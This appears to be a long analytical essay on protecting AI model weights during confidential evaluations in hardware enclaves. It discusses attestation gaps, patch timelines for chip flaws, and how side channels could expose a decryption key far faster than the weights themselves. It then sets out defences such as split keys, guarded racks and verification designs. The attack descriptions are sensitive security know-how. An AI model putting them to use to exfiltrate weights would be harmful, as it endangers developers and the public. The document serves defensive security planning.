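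A public log could also expose selective reporting. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best result. If a regulator required every audit to be logged, outsiders would see the other 26 tests.

The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. By the researchers' prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives the GPU ratio as 21.7, but that matches the ratio between the processor without an enclave and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Pour Demain's measurements suggest it could be much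 lower.

Because memory was limited, the researchers had to compress the model by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model. Differences in how much text each version could process also contributed to the gap. Their system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, which lets a developer audit the small version and sell the large one. But the proof does not show that the two behave alike, and a 7.5-point gap on a simple test is a reason to audit the model customers will use.

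The same difficulty arises with dangerous capabilities. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators often want a version without safety training, because refusals reveal little about its abilities. Developers do not sell that version, so its hash will never match that of the model customers use. Schnabl and colleagues say their preparation step could also cover later training. The enclave could then certify that the public model was produced from the tested one by a specific round of safety training, and the evaluator could separately test whether the public version's safeguards work.

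A matching hash also doesn't verify settings outside the weights file. Hidden instructions, safety filters and the method of choosing each word can all change a model's behaviour. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how attestation can miss such settings. WhatsApp's enclave loaded configuration files after the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used them to run harmful code on the system. A serving enclave for audited models would have to measure its settings along with the weights, and the developer would need a new audit, or at least a new signed record, whenever it changed either.

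## Why a patch does not undo a leak of weights

Chip vendors fix many of the enclave flaws that researchers report to them, and attestation lets a developer refuse any server that lacks the fix. This protects future evaluations but can't recover weights that someone has already copied, so a developer needs to know how long flaws stay exploitable and how much an attacker can take in that time.

### How a vendor recovers from a flaw

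Intel calls its repair process trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. It often begins when researchers privately report a flaw to Intel. Under an embargo, both sides then keep the flaw secret until an agreed date while Intel's engineers write new microcode or firmware.

The fix then has to reach the servers. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a cloud operator can replace a faulty TDX module without restarting the server if its hypervisor supports this. Other fixes have to be part of the BIOS, so each server maker adds Intel's code to its own BIOS, and the operator installs the result. Some of these fixes also require a full power-down, which interrupts every customer on the machine. AMD also distributes its platform firmware through server makers and tells customers to ask them for it.

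Next, Intel raises the security version that it considers up to date. The patched machine needs new credentials to prove that it has reached this version, so Intel tells operators to obtain a new certificate for each machine's provisioning key. Even an honest operator's machine can still fail attestation after a recovery. For such cases, Intel's support page *Encountered Error* recommends installing the server maker's latest BIOS and resetting SGX to its factory settings.

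Finally, the developer's verifier has to start rejecting machines that run the old version. Intel publishes the stricter data for this check on the day it discloses a flaw, but a verifier that doesn't request the early version receives that data only 12 months later. For the TDX flaws that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026, the default data changes on 10 February 2027. In December 2026, a verifier with default settings therefore still rates a server that lacks only those fixes as up to date.

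Intel explains that cloud companies need time to patch all their servers, so customers may have to accept outdated machines for a while to keep their services running. One of its sample policies allows a seven-month grace period, which is sensible for a company that would otherwise have to shut down a working service. But a developer lending its weights for a two-week test can wait for a patched server, so it should ask for the early data and allow no grace period.

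### What a recovery restores

A completed recovery lets the developer trust patched machines again, at least until someone finds another flaw. If the attacker stole an attestation key, the verifier can refuse reports signed with it. But the attacker keeps everything they copied before the recovery, including any weights.

A patch cannot undo a leak, but for many secrets that is acceptable. When thieves steal payment card numbers, the bank cancels the cards and issues new ones. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it, and a company can replace a stolen payment key. These secrets are valuable only because some system accepts them, and the system's owner can make it stop accepting them.

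Weights are valuable in themselves because a thief can run them, or train away the model's safeguards, without anyone's permission. The developer can encrypt its own copy with a new key, but the old key still decrypts any old encrypted copy. Training a better model also leaves the stolen one usable.

The theft matters less as the model ages. The model's commercial value falls when competitors release better ones. The danger of misuse lasts until anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, because the stolen copy gives criminals or a hostile state an ability they would not otherwise have. A developer cannot know when that will happen, so it has to plan for encrypted copies of the weights to stay secure for years after a short evaluation.

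### Two products that depended on SGX

*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, also known as SGX.Fail, examined how TCB recovery worked in practice for six common SGX flaws. It found that computer makers took almost two months after public disclosure to release BIOS updates. Some products had an update before the disclosure, while others got one several months later or not at all.

The researchers then attacked two real products. One was Secret Network, the blockchain platform that keeps the same master key in an enclave on every participating computer. Intel learned of ÆPIC Leak, the flaw in the interrupt controller, on 5 December 2021, and the public learned of it on 9 August 2022. Intel initially planned to complete the TCB recovery seven months later, in March 2023. In the meantime, its attestation service kept accepting vulnerable machines, even though the attack code was public.

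The researchers bought a vulnerable computer and registered it by following Secret Network's ordinary instructions. The network sent the computer a copy of the master key, encrypted so that only an enclave on that machine could open it. The researchers used ÆPIC Leak to extract the key as the enclave decrypted it. With the key, they could have decrypted every private transaction since the network began.

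Secret Network's developers froze registration on 4 October, three days after the researchers had confirmed the problem. But an attacker needed to register only once, so anyone who had obtained a sealed copy in the 56 days since the public disclosure could extract the key later without contacting the network. The developers estimated that 4 per cent of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, not counting attackers who had hidden their preparations. Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November, and Secret Network began work on a way to change the master key, but neither step could restore the secrecy of past transactions.

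An AI evaluation could repeat this mistake if its program saved a sealed copy of the weights' key on the server's disk, perhaps to make restarts faster. The operator could keep the disk and the processor, decline all updates, and wait for someone to publish a flaw that exposes the key. The program should therefore hold the key only in memory and request it again after every restart.

The other product was PowerDVD, which plays film discs on a home computer and uses SGX to protect the keys that decrypt them. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted outdated machines because it could not expect ordinary customers to install BIOS updates. The researchers used Foreshadow to steal the attestation keys from such a machine. They then ran CyberLink's code outside any enclave, and the company's service sent them the disc keys. Intel had issued fixes for Foreshadow, but these did not protect CyberLink while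 its service accepted machines without them.

Both products had to deal with many more computers than an evaluation does, perhaps thousands, all belonging to strangers. A developer renting a few servers can set a much stricter policy. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* recommends planning for the next recovery in advance, and suggests that Secret Network could freeze registration automatically as soon as a flaw becomes public. A key management system could likewise refuse every request until someone has checked whether the new flaw affects the rented servers.

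### How long recent flaws stayed open

The dates for recent attacks on AMD's servers suggest that recovery still takes months. Uko, writing for Tom's Hardware, reports that AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, about eight months before it told the public. Researchers reported BreakFAST on 26 September 2025. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, dates the firmware for one family of server chips to 15 December. AMD published its bulletin the following May.

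AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall 12 August 2026, so it must have known of both before then. Going by the dates in The Hacker News, the platform firmware was due about 12 to 16 weeks after that date for Skyfall and 16 to 20 weeks after it for Mior.

| Flaw | Vendor knew by | Public disclosure | Platform firmware or completed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ÆPIC Leak | 5 December 2021 | 9 August 2022 | 29 November 2022 |
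| Fabricked | August 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | 26 September 2025 | May 2026 | By mid-December 2025 |
| Skyfall | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | Planned for November 2026 |
| Mior | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | Planned for December 2026 |
| TEE.fail on AMD | October 2025 | October 2025 | None planned |

The AMD dates in the last column are when the company released the firmware to server makers, so customers received it later. If the makers took another two months, as in the SGX.Fail survey, Mior's fix would reach many servers in early 2027. This is a rough guess, because the survey covered older products and measured the delay from public disclosure.

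The table also leaves out the time before anyone reported each flaw to the vendor. A chip may have had the flaw since it went on sale, and an attacker could have found it before the researchers did. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, so a developer has to keep attackers away from the server rather than wait for one.

### Why a slow leak can be fatal

Many side channels leak data slowly, which seems reassuring when the secret is a huge file. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, and an attacker can read 1,000 bytes a second. Copying the weights would take

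10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 1,000 = 10<sup>9</sup> seconds,

which is about 32 years. In a 30-day evaluation, the attacker would get 2.6 gigabytes, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the model. That fragment would be of little use.

At the same speed, the attacker could read the 32-byte decryption key in

32 ÷ 1,000 = 0.032 seconds,

or 32 milliseconds. With the key and a stored copy of the encrypted file, the attacker gets the whole model as fast as a disk can read it.

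Encrypting the file in pieces would not help much. If the developer used a separate key for each gigabyte, the attacker would need 1,000 keys, which add up to 32,000 bytes and would take 32 seconds to read.

A recent attack on ordinary Linux computers shows that an attacker can steal secrets even when reading memory slowly. Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT found a way around one of Linux's defences against speculative leaks on older AMD processors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026) that they read the kernel's memory at an average of 5.47 bytes a second with about 92 per cent accuracy. In five of ten tests, they found and read the file that holds the machine's password hashes, in an average of 18 minutes. In *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), AMD attributes the problem to the way Linux implements the defence.

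At that speed, reading a terabyte would take about 5,800 years, and reading a 32-byte key about six seconds. If the accuracy applied to each byte separately, a single reading would produce the correct key only about 7 per cent of the time. But an attacker could read the key five times in half a minute and keep the most common value of each byte. If the errors were independent, this would produce the correct key more than 85 per cent of the time. The attack did not target an enclave, and finding the secret in memory took much longer than reading it.

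Erasing the key after loading the weights forces a later attacker to copy the weights themselves, which takes far longer than copying the key if the leak is slow. An operator who controls the hypervisor can avoid this by attacking while the weights are loading. Erasing the key also does not help against attacks such as Mior, which let the attacker copy the virtual machine's memory directly.

Using more servers can also speed up a leak. If a developer serves a model from 1,000 machines and an attacker can read a different part of the weights from each, a leak of 1,000 bytes a second per machine adds up to a terabyte in less than 12 days. An evaluation on one or two servers does not have this weakness.

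### A rough model of the risk

Because stealing the key takes so little time, the attacker mainly needs one usable flaw and access to the server at some point during the evaluation. A simple model has four inputs:

- λ, the flaw rate: how many flaws a year appear that would expose the key to this attacker
- *W*, the window: how long each flaw stays usable, in years, before the developer's verifier rejects vulnerable machines
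- *T*, the residence time: how long the weights or their key are on the server, in years
- *a*, the chance that an attacker has the necessary access and decides to use it.

A flaw is usable during the evaluation if its window overlaps with the residence time. The window can open at any time from *W* years before the weights arrive until the moment they leave, a period of *W* + *T* years. On average, λ(*W* + *T*) flaws will appear in that period. If they appear independently of each other, the chance of at least one is 1 − e<sup>−λ(*W* + *T*)</sup>, so the chance of theft is

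*P* = *a* × (1 − e<sup>−λ(*W* + *T*)</sup>)

As an illustration, suppose one such flaw appears each year and stays usable for six months, the evaluation lasts two weeks, and the chance that someone has access and tries is 1 per cent. The exponent is 1 × (0.5 + 0.04) = 0.54, so there is a 42 per cent chance that a usable flaw exists, and the chance of theft is 0.42 per cent. The table changes one input at a time.

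| Case | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| The illustration above | 0.42% |
| The evaluation lasts one day | 0.40% |
| The window is one month instead of six | 0.11% |
| Five flaws appear each year | 0.93% |
| A usable flaw exists that the vendor will not fix | 1% |

Shortening the evaluation barely helps in this model, because a flaw that is open for six months is probably open on any particular day. Rejecting vulnerable machines sooner helps much more. But the model somewhat understates the benefit of short evaluations because it keeps *a* fixed, when an attacker who has a year to bribe a technician is more likely to succeed than one who has a day. Short evaluations also limit slow leaks that copy the weights directly.

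The parties choose *T*, and they can shorten part of *W* with a strict verifier. Nobody knows the other inputs well. Published flaws give a poor estimate of λ. Intel's guidance lists 24 security advisories in the five TCB recoveries from February 2024 to February 2026, and 11 of them required action on its fifth-generation Xeon servers. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws in November 2026, including critical ones in TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending. Many of these flaws probably could not expose a key, but criminals and intelligence agencies do not publish the flaws they find.

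The chance of access is even harder to estimate. It depends on how many people at the operator could carry out the attack, what someone would pay them, and whether a government would order it. There is little public data on any of these, and a careful thief might leave no trace. The model gives about one chance in 10,000 with λ at 0.2 and *a* at 0.1 per cent, and about one in 12 with λ at 3 and *a* at 10 per cent. Neither pair of values is absurd, so the model is better for comparing precautions than for deciding whether an evaluation is safe.

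The risk also grows with the number of evaluations. Twenty evaluations, each with a 0.42 per cent risk, would carry a combined risk of about 8 per cent if the risks were independent. The combined risk would be lower if all 20 used the same operator, because most of the uncertainty is about whether that operator is honest.

### Whether ordinary servers are already worse

Defenders of enclaves can reply that this standard is too strict. Developers already keep the weights of their commercial models on many servers to serve customers. On servers without enclaves, administrators can read the memory without exploiting a flaw in the chip. Mior acknowledges that its attack gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, because users of those machines already have to trust the host.

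Flaws in ordinary cloud software can also leak far more data than most side channels. A Linux flaw disclosed in November 2026 let a customer's virtual machine read the host's memory on AMD servers that allow virtual machines to run inside other virtual machines. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used it to read 127 gigabytes of memory from a server at DigitalOcean, an American cloud company. That is enough to hold a sizeable model. If memory encryption was working, such an attacker should have seen only ciphertext from any confidential virtual machine on the server.

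So an enclave can be much safer than an ordinary server despite its flaws, but it lowers the total risk only if it replaces one rather than holding an extra copy of the weights. Suppose a developer's existing servers carry a 5 per cent chance of theft over the model's useful life. One evaluation in an enclave, with a 0.42 per cent chance of theft, would raise the total to about 5.4 per cent. If the developer also replaced its existing servers with enclaves, reducing their risk to 2 per cent, the total would fall to about 2.4 per cent, even with the evaluation.

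The comparison is fair when the company that would host the enclave already has the same weights on its ordinary servers, because the evaluation then exposes the weights to few new people. The Gemini pilot came close to this, since Google tested a commercial model in its own cloud. The comparison is also fair when the alternative is to run the same deep test on an ordinary rented server, because the enclave then keeps out some attackers and exposes the weights to hardly any new ones.

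It is less fair when a developer keeps its weights in its own guarded buildings and would send them to an outside cloud only for the evaluation. The cloud operator's staff, suppliers and government could then reach weights they could not reach before. A developer might also accept a less trustworthy operator because the server has an enclave, and lose more security than the enclave adds.

The model under test may not be on any customer-facing server, because the developer may keep unreleased models and versions without safety training on a few closely guarded machines. The right baseline for the enclave's risk is then the risk on those machines, which could be far lower than on the commercial servers. If black-box queries would answer the evaluator's question equally well, the developer can leave the weights where they are and avoid making another copy.

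## Ways to rely on fewer parties

Developers cannot predict the next enclave flaw, but they can arrange an evaluation so that fewer people and companies could exploit it. The measures below reduce reliance on particular parties, although some require trusting a new one, such as a guard.

| Measure | Whom the parties can trust less | Main cost | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the key to the weights | Any single key administrator | Slower approvals | Yes |
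| Reports from two vendors | Either vendor, but only if both must fail | Duplicate hardware and checks | Partly |
| Single-use keys and no stored copy | The storage operator; anyone who steals a key later | Resending the weights after every restart | Yes |
| Proof of location | Distant holders of stolen attestation keys | Extra equipment; reveals where machines are | Only rough estimates |
| Guarded racks and joint custody | Technicians and site staff | Guards and a separate room | Yes, but not as a standard cloud service |
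| Memory with freshness | Anyone who can reach the memory modules | Some speed and memory | Not for large memories |
| Open designs for the root of trust | The root of trust's designer | Years of chip development | In some products |
| Formal proofs of software | The software's authors and reviewers | Work to define what to prove | For limited properties |
| Network taps and re-execution | The maker of any chip both sides would share | Guards and duplicate computers | Not as a complete system |

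### Splitting the key to the weights

In the running example, one key management system holds the whole key, so a bribed administrator could release it. The developer can instead divide the key into shares. Treat the key *K* as a large number, choose a random number *r*, and give holder number *i* the share

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *K* + *r* × *i* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. Any two holders can solve for *K*, but one share alone is consistent with every possible key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the general method, which can require any chosen number of holders, in 1979.

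If three people hold shares and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on the most valuable models and their keys, enforced by split keys or approval software. Splitting the key is safer, because approval software may leave the whole key on one server, and anyone who takes over that server can skip the approvals. The American research organisation RAND (2024) similarly recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every full copy of the weights.

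Products for splitting keys have existed for years. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, requires at least three of seven officers to unlock the key that secures the root of the domain name system.

A forged attestation report would still fool every holder who checks only that report, so the holders should check different things. One could verify the signature and firmware versions, while another confirms by phone that a test is due and counts how many times the key has already been released. The second holder would notice if the cloud operator started a duplicate enclave and requested the key again.

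Splitting the key cannot protect it after the shares are released to the enclave. The enclave has to combine them to decrypt the weights, and an attack such as Skyfall could then read the complete key.

### When two vendors are better than one

Requiring attestation from two vendors reduces risk only if an attacker has to defeat both. Suppose the two vendors' products have independent chances *p* and *q* of failing. If the attacker needs both to fail, the chance of a successful attack is *p* × *q*. If either failure is enough, the chance is *p* + *q* − *p* × *q*. When *p* and *q* are both 5 per cent, the chance is 0.25 per cent if both must fail and 9.75 per cent if either failure is enough.

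A server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU has the higher risk, because the unencrypted weights pass through both. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that processors, GPUs, firmware and cloud-provided components may now all contribute evidence to attestation. More signatures can help a verifier notice a bad component, but each one can also add another party that must not fail.

To lower the risk in network encryption, Thiergart and colleagues follow a US National Security Agency rule and place two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row. The second device receives only data that the first has already encrypted, so a flaw in one does not expose the message. This arrangement is hard to apply to processors, because the processor that runs the model has to work on the unencrypted weights.

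Using two vendors can still protect the release of the decryption key. The developer could give one share of the key to a checking program in an AMD enclave and another to a checking program in an Intel enclave. Each program would examine the evaluation server before releasing its share, so a thief would have to defeat either both checkers or the evaluation server itself.

The parties could also run the same test on machines from two vendors and compare the scores. An attacker would then have to corrupt both machines in the same way to falsify the result undetected. But each machine would hold the weights and the tests, so a breach of either one could leak them.

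A better long-term option is to remove the need to trust one of the vendors. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to control access to their own memory without relying on the main processor. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the main processor from the trusted computing base. Building this into commercial chips takes years, so customers have to ask for it while vendors are still designing the chips.

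### Leaving no encrypted copy behind

Short sessions do little against flaws that remain exploitable for months, but single-use keys and direct delivery can limit what an attacker keeps. The developer can send the weights straight to the enclave over a connection encrypted with a key that both ends create for that session and then erase. An attacker who later breaks into the developer's key management system would not find a key that decrypts a recording of the transfer.

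The overhead is modest for one server. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, and the developer has to send it again after each restart. The operator can still record the encrypted traffic, so an attack that captures the session key during the transfer would expose the weights.

Delivering an encrypted disk by hand would leave no recording of the transfer on the operator's network. Thiergart and colleagues require this for large transfers between "Weight Enclaves", their term for isolated networks inside guarded buildings rather than hardware enclaves. This method relies on the courier and the room's guards to keep the disk safe.

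Keeping encrypted copies away from the operator also makes limits on outgoing data much more useful. RAND recommends cables or other hardware that cap the total output from machines with highly valuable weights, for example at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that cap averages about 1,600 bytes a second. A 32-byte key could still get out in a fiftieth of a second, but a thief without the encrypted file could not use it.

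A cap on a server's output rate can still allow a normal test. In RAND's example, a server releases 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, or roughly two megabytes of text, would take about five hours to release. Large sets of activations would take far longer.

RAND warns that the output cap should account for compression, because a thief might get a useful model by copying only four bits of each weight. Some of its experts considered output limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

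### Proving where the machine is

A developer also needs to know that a valid report comes from the guarded server rather than an attacker's workshop. To check this, a computer at a known site can send the chip a random challenge and time the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond or less means the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. An attacker can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal.

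This could expose a forged report sent from another continent, but not one sent from a nearby building. NVIDIA's optional location software uses the same principle, so it can better support claims about a country or region than about a particular room.

Faster measurements might identify a single server. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, proposes asking a machine for random pieces of data it should have in memory. Reading them locally takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching them from another server adds one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of telling neighbouring servers apart over a network.

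A simpler approach is to put a small device holding one key share in the guarded room and connect it to the server with a short cable. Someone who stole an attestation key elsewhere would not have that share. The developer would still need a trusted person to install the device and check that nobody had extended the cable.

### Guarding the rack together

The hardware's location matters because it determines who guards it. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present in rooms that hold the most valuable weights, and maintenance workers to be escorted at all times. Interlocking doors stop an intruder from following someone in. The researchers also call for important hardware to be physically inspected, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

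For a double-blind evaluation, the developer and the evaluator could each supply a guard and a lock, so that neither could open the rack alone. This would particularly help an evaluator whose tests run in the developer's building, because the developer's technicians could no longer attach a memory interposer unobserved.

A rack that cuts the power when someone opens it is more useful than a seal that only shows tampering, which may reveal a theft too late. When the power is cut, the enclave loses its key, and the developer can refuse to supply it again until both guards have inspected the server. The parties also need to inspect the memory modules before the first session, in case someone altered them before delivery.

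RAND doubts that standard cloud services can provide the isolation it recommends for protection against state attackers. It considers a cloud arrangement inadequate unless the customer's hardware has at least its own room. Commercial customers can build such a room, but they would lose much of the convenience of renting a server.

### Memory that rejects old data

Better memory protection could reduce the need for guards. Checks that only detect altered data are not enough, as DDRop's forged measurement showed.

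Memory with integrity and freshness protection would stop an interposer from replaying old data or silently dropping writes. If the encryption also used a new version number for each write, an observer could no longer match repeated values as TEE.fail did. Together, these protections would remove much of the need to trust data-centre technicians and anyone who handles the memory modules.

*Secure Scattered Memory* suggests the slowdown would be acceptable, but its design is not on the market. Such memory also would not have stopped Skyfall, which reads data inside the processor, or Staleus, which misuses the processor's own security firmware.

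### Open chip designs and closed factories

Outsiders can inspect a root of trust more thoroughly if its design is public. Google and its partners developed OpenTitan, an open security chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra, an open component that manufacturers can build into larger chips to measure firmware and help those chips prove their identity. Gloria Z notes that commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use open silicon.

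With an open design, researchers can look for mistakes in start-up checks without first reconstructing the checks from patents and driver code, as Gu and colleagues had to do for the H100. Customers then rely less on the designer's claims, but still rely on whoever makes the chip. Caliptra, an open root of trust, also covers only a small part of a server processor, so it could correctly sign a report while the processor's closed cache or memory controller leaked the weights.

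Nobody can fully check that a finished chip matches its published design. Cankaya cites researchers who created a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of parts of a chip, without adding circuits or altering the layout. Such a change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. An auditor could watch the factory, but Gloria Z points out that everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

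A vendor that puts a secret key into each chip could also keep a copy. Gloria Z suggests deriving the secret from tiny random differences between chips, using a "physically unclonable function", so that the vendor does not have to choose it. Someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips, and a dishonest recorder could add false ones. Sharing that job among several organisations would make false entries harder to add.

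### What a software proof can show

Formal verification mathematically proves that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, while ordinary testing checks only the inputs that someone tries. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so users do not have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

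An evaluation program depends on many outside libraries, so this could remove flaws that reviewers would miss. The developer and evaluator would not need to trust the libraries' authors as much, and it would be harder for an evaluator's input to take over the program. This would be most useful for code that reads untrusted files, checks attestation reports or limits output.

The parties still need to check exactly what each proof establishes. The proofs for one RISC-V library, for example, show that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs or every program that might use the library. A program without memory errors can still send the weights to the wrong person, so the evaluation program needs a separate proof about what it releases.

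Software proofs assume that the processor executes instructions correctly and keeps its memory private. The Foreshadow, TEE.fail and DDRop attacks broke such assumptions without needing a bug in the victim's software.

Engineers can also prove properties of a chip's design, but a proof does not show that the factory built the chip as designed. The method works best on small devices. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research project that used a separate chip to check a processor's work before releasing any output. The checking chip's design was only 3,543 lines long, which makes a proof realistic, but a modern GPU is far more complex.

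### MIRI's design without a shared trusted chip

Cankaya concludes that rival states should stop trying to build a complex chip that both can trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades on that problem and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's working draft instead proposes letting each side use its own computers and making their results agree.

The design is meant to help governments check compliance with an AI treaty. It would let one government see what a rival's data centre has been computing without learning its secrets. An optical splitter copies the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers to a network tap, a simple device that hashes it. The inspecting government receives only the hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps either the traffic or a way to reproduce it.

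Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to enter the matching data into an isolated area of the data centre that holds at least three small computer clusters. The owner trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies another. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the AI computation and tests whether it followed the treaty. A result leaves the area only if the clusters agree, and both governments see the same output.

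The shared components are simple enough to inspect. An optical splitter can consist of two fused glass fibres, and one-way links stop data from flowing back. A small trusted controller can also use a powerful, untrusted GPU. The controller sends the GPU the inputs but not the answer the owner claimed, so a tampered GPU cannot simply return that answer.

Rounding can make the same AI calculation produce slightly different results on different hardware, so the owner has to record details such as the chip model, the software version and how many requests the servers processed together. Cankaya argues that the clusters can then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on other hardware.

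Random checks can catch widespread cheating at low cost. If a fraction *p* of computations break the rules and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 3,000 checks, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating that affects one computation in 1,000. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

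This approach is more promising than a hardware enclave for a treaty between rivals, because neither side needs to trust the other's chip makers. It still relies heavily on guards, who have to stop people from bypassing the taps and detect radio or power-line signals that could carry data out of the isolated area. Cankaya also leaves open how to securely install and power the equipment. Engineers have built some of the parts, but not the whole system.

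The design does not directly replace an enclave in a double-blind evaluation. It sends the same inputs to every cluster, so the developer's cluster would see the evaluator's tests. The evaluator's cluster would also handle unencrypted weights. Cankaya says even a few leaked bits could matter there, and a dishonest cluster could leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the others.

Like Ansari's tamper-evident hardware, the design relies on deterrence, which works less well against a thief who needs to succeed only once.

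Cankaya suggests zero-knowledge proofs as a future alternative. They let the owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing its private data, and they need no trusted chip. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on a single A100 GPU to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's pass over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving 500 test answers of up to that length would take about 4.6 days. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much computing.

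Zero-knowledge proofs could be worth their overhead for a valuable evaluation. A proof could show that answers came from a particular set of hidden weights, which would help prevent a developer from substituting another model. But the developer would run the computation and therefore see the tests, so these proofs are a good option when the evaluator doesn't need to reuse questions. Most current methods also reveal the model's architecture.

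### What RAND asks of enclaves

RAND sees a role for enclaves in protecting weights, but alongside other defences. Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels. Level 3 is meant to resist capable criminal groups and insiders, level 4 to resist most state operations, and level 5 to resist the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Level 4 calls for confidential computing "when available" and sets three conditions:

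- The enclave has to protect against physical attacks.
- It has to create the key that encrypts the weights and keep that key inside.
- It may run only audited, signed code that releases nothing except the model's responses.

Current cloud servers do not fully meet these conditions. Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the memory bus from their threat models, so their processors do not meet the condition on physical attacks. The running example also does not meet the condition on keys, because the developer creates the key outside the enclave. It would come closer if the developer sent the weights over a temporary connection and the enclave encrypted any local copy with its own key.

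The limit on output conflicts with one of the main reasons for using an enclave, which is to let evaluators study a model's internal values. Thiergart and colleagues allow interpretability work on their isolated networks, but they ban interactive programming there and require all code to pass testing and carry an approved signature. An evaluator would have to submit every new experiment for approval, which would be slow but would give the developer a chance to find code that leaks weights.

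RAND also asks for four independent layers of security at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. An enclave could count as one layer, but its attestation, memory encryption and key release would not count as three separate layers, because a single flaw such as Mior can defeat all three. Guards and a hardware limit on output are better candidates for separate layers.

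RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing could make weights much more secure, though they considered it not ready for production in mid-2024. They disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

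Later work extends these recommendations without replacing the levels for weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the framework to the methods and know-how behind AI systems. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their March 2026 draft for the SL5 Task Force, a separate non-profit group that wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, such as buildings and new chip features. The group does not know whether suitable AI chips will be ready in time.

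RAND's more general guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is less careful about physical attacks. It lists commercial products and repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". BadRAM had already disproved this as a general claim in 2024. Developers with valuable weights should follow the stricter conditions in RAND's 2024 report and ask cloud providers to show how they meet each one.
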